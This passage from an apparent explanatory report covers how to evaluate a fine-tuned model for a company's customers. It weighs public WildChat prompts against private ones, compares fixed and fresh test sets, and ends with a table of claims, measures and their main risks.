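Real prompts are more convincing but harder for outsiders to check. A public chat log is a compromise. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated OpenAI's replay with about 100,000 WildChat conversations that were two to three years old. On average, the predicted rates of misbehavior were within a factor of about three of the real rates. But for six kinds of misbehavior connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat may therefore be a reasonable substitute for Marlow's email requests but a poor one for work on uploaded files.

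The company can publish its WildChat prompts, both versions' answers to them, its exclusion rules and the judge's instructions. For the private test, it can publish the stratum shares, sample sizes and win rates. Outsiders can then repeat the WildChat test in full and see how much its result differs from that of the private test.

Using the same prompts for every release makes results comparable over time, but the prompts gradually become less typical of users' requests, and developers may start tuning the model to them. New prompts avoid this but make it harder to tell whether the model or the requests have changed. The company could keep 200 private prompts fixed and draw the rest again for each release. Results on the fixed prompts would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, small enough to detect a large change.

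| Claim | Prompts | Measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow's customers prefer the new version | Recent requests, one per customer, from accounts that supplied no training prompts | Win rate against the SFT version, weighted to the true shares and reported by stratum | The judge's preferences differ from the customers' |
| The training helps with other requests | WildChat prompts of both familiar and unfamiliar kinds | Win rate with the same opponent and judge | The chat log is old and contains few tasks with files or tools |
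| The model has lost no skills | At least two benchmarks for each skill the training could affect | Change in correct answers on the same questions, compared with a tolerance set in advance | The loss is in an untested skill, or a change in answer format looks like a loss |
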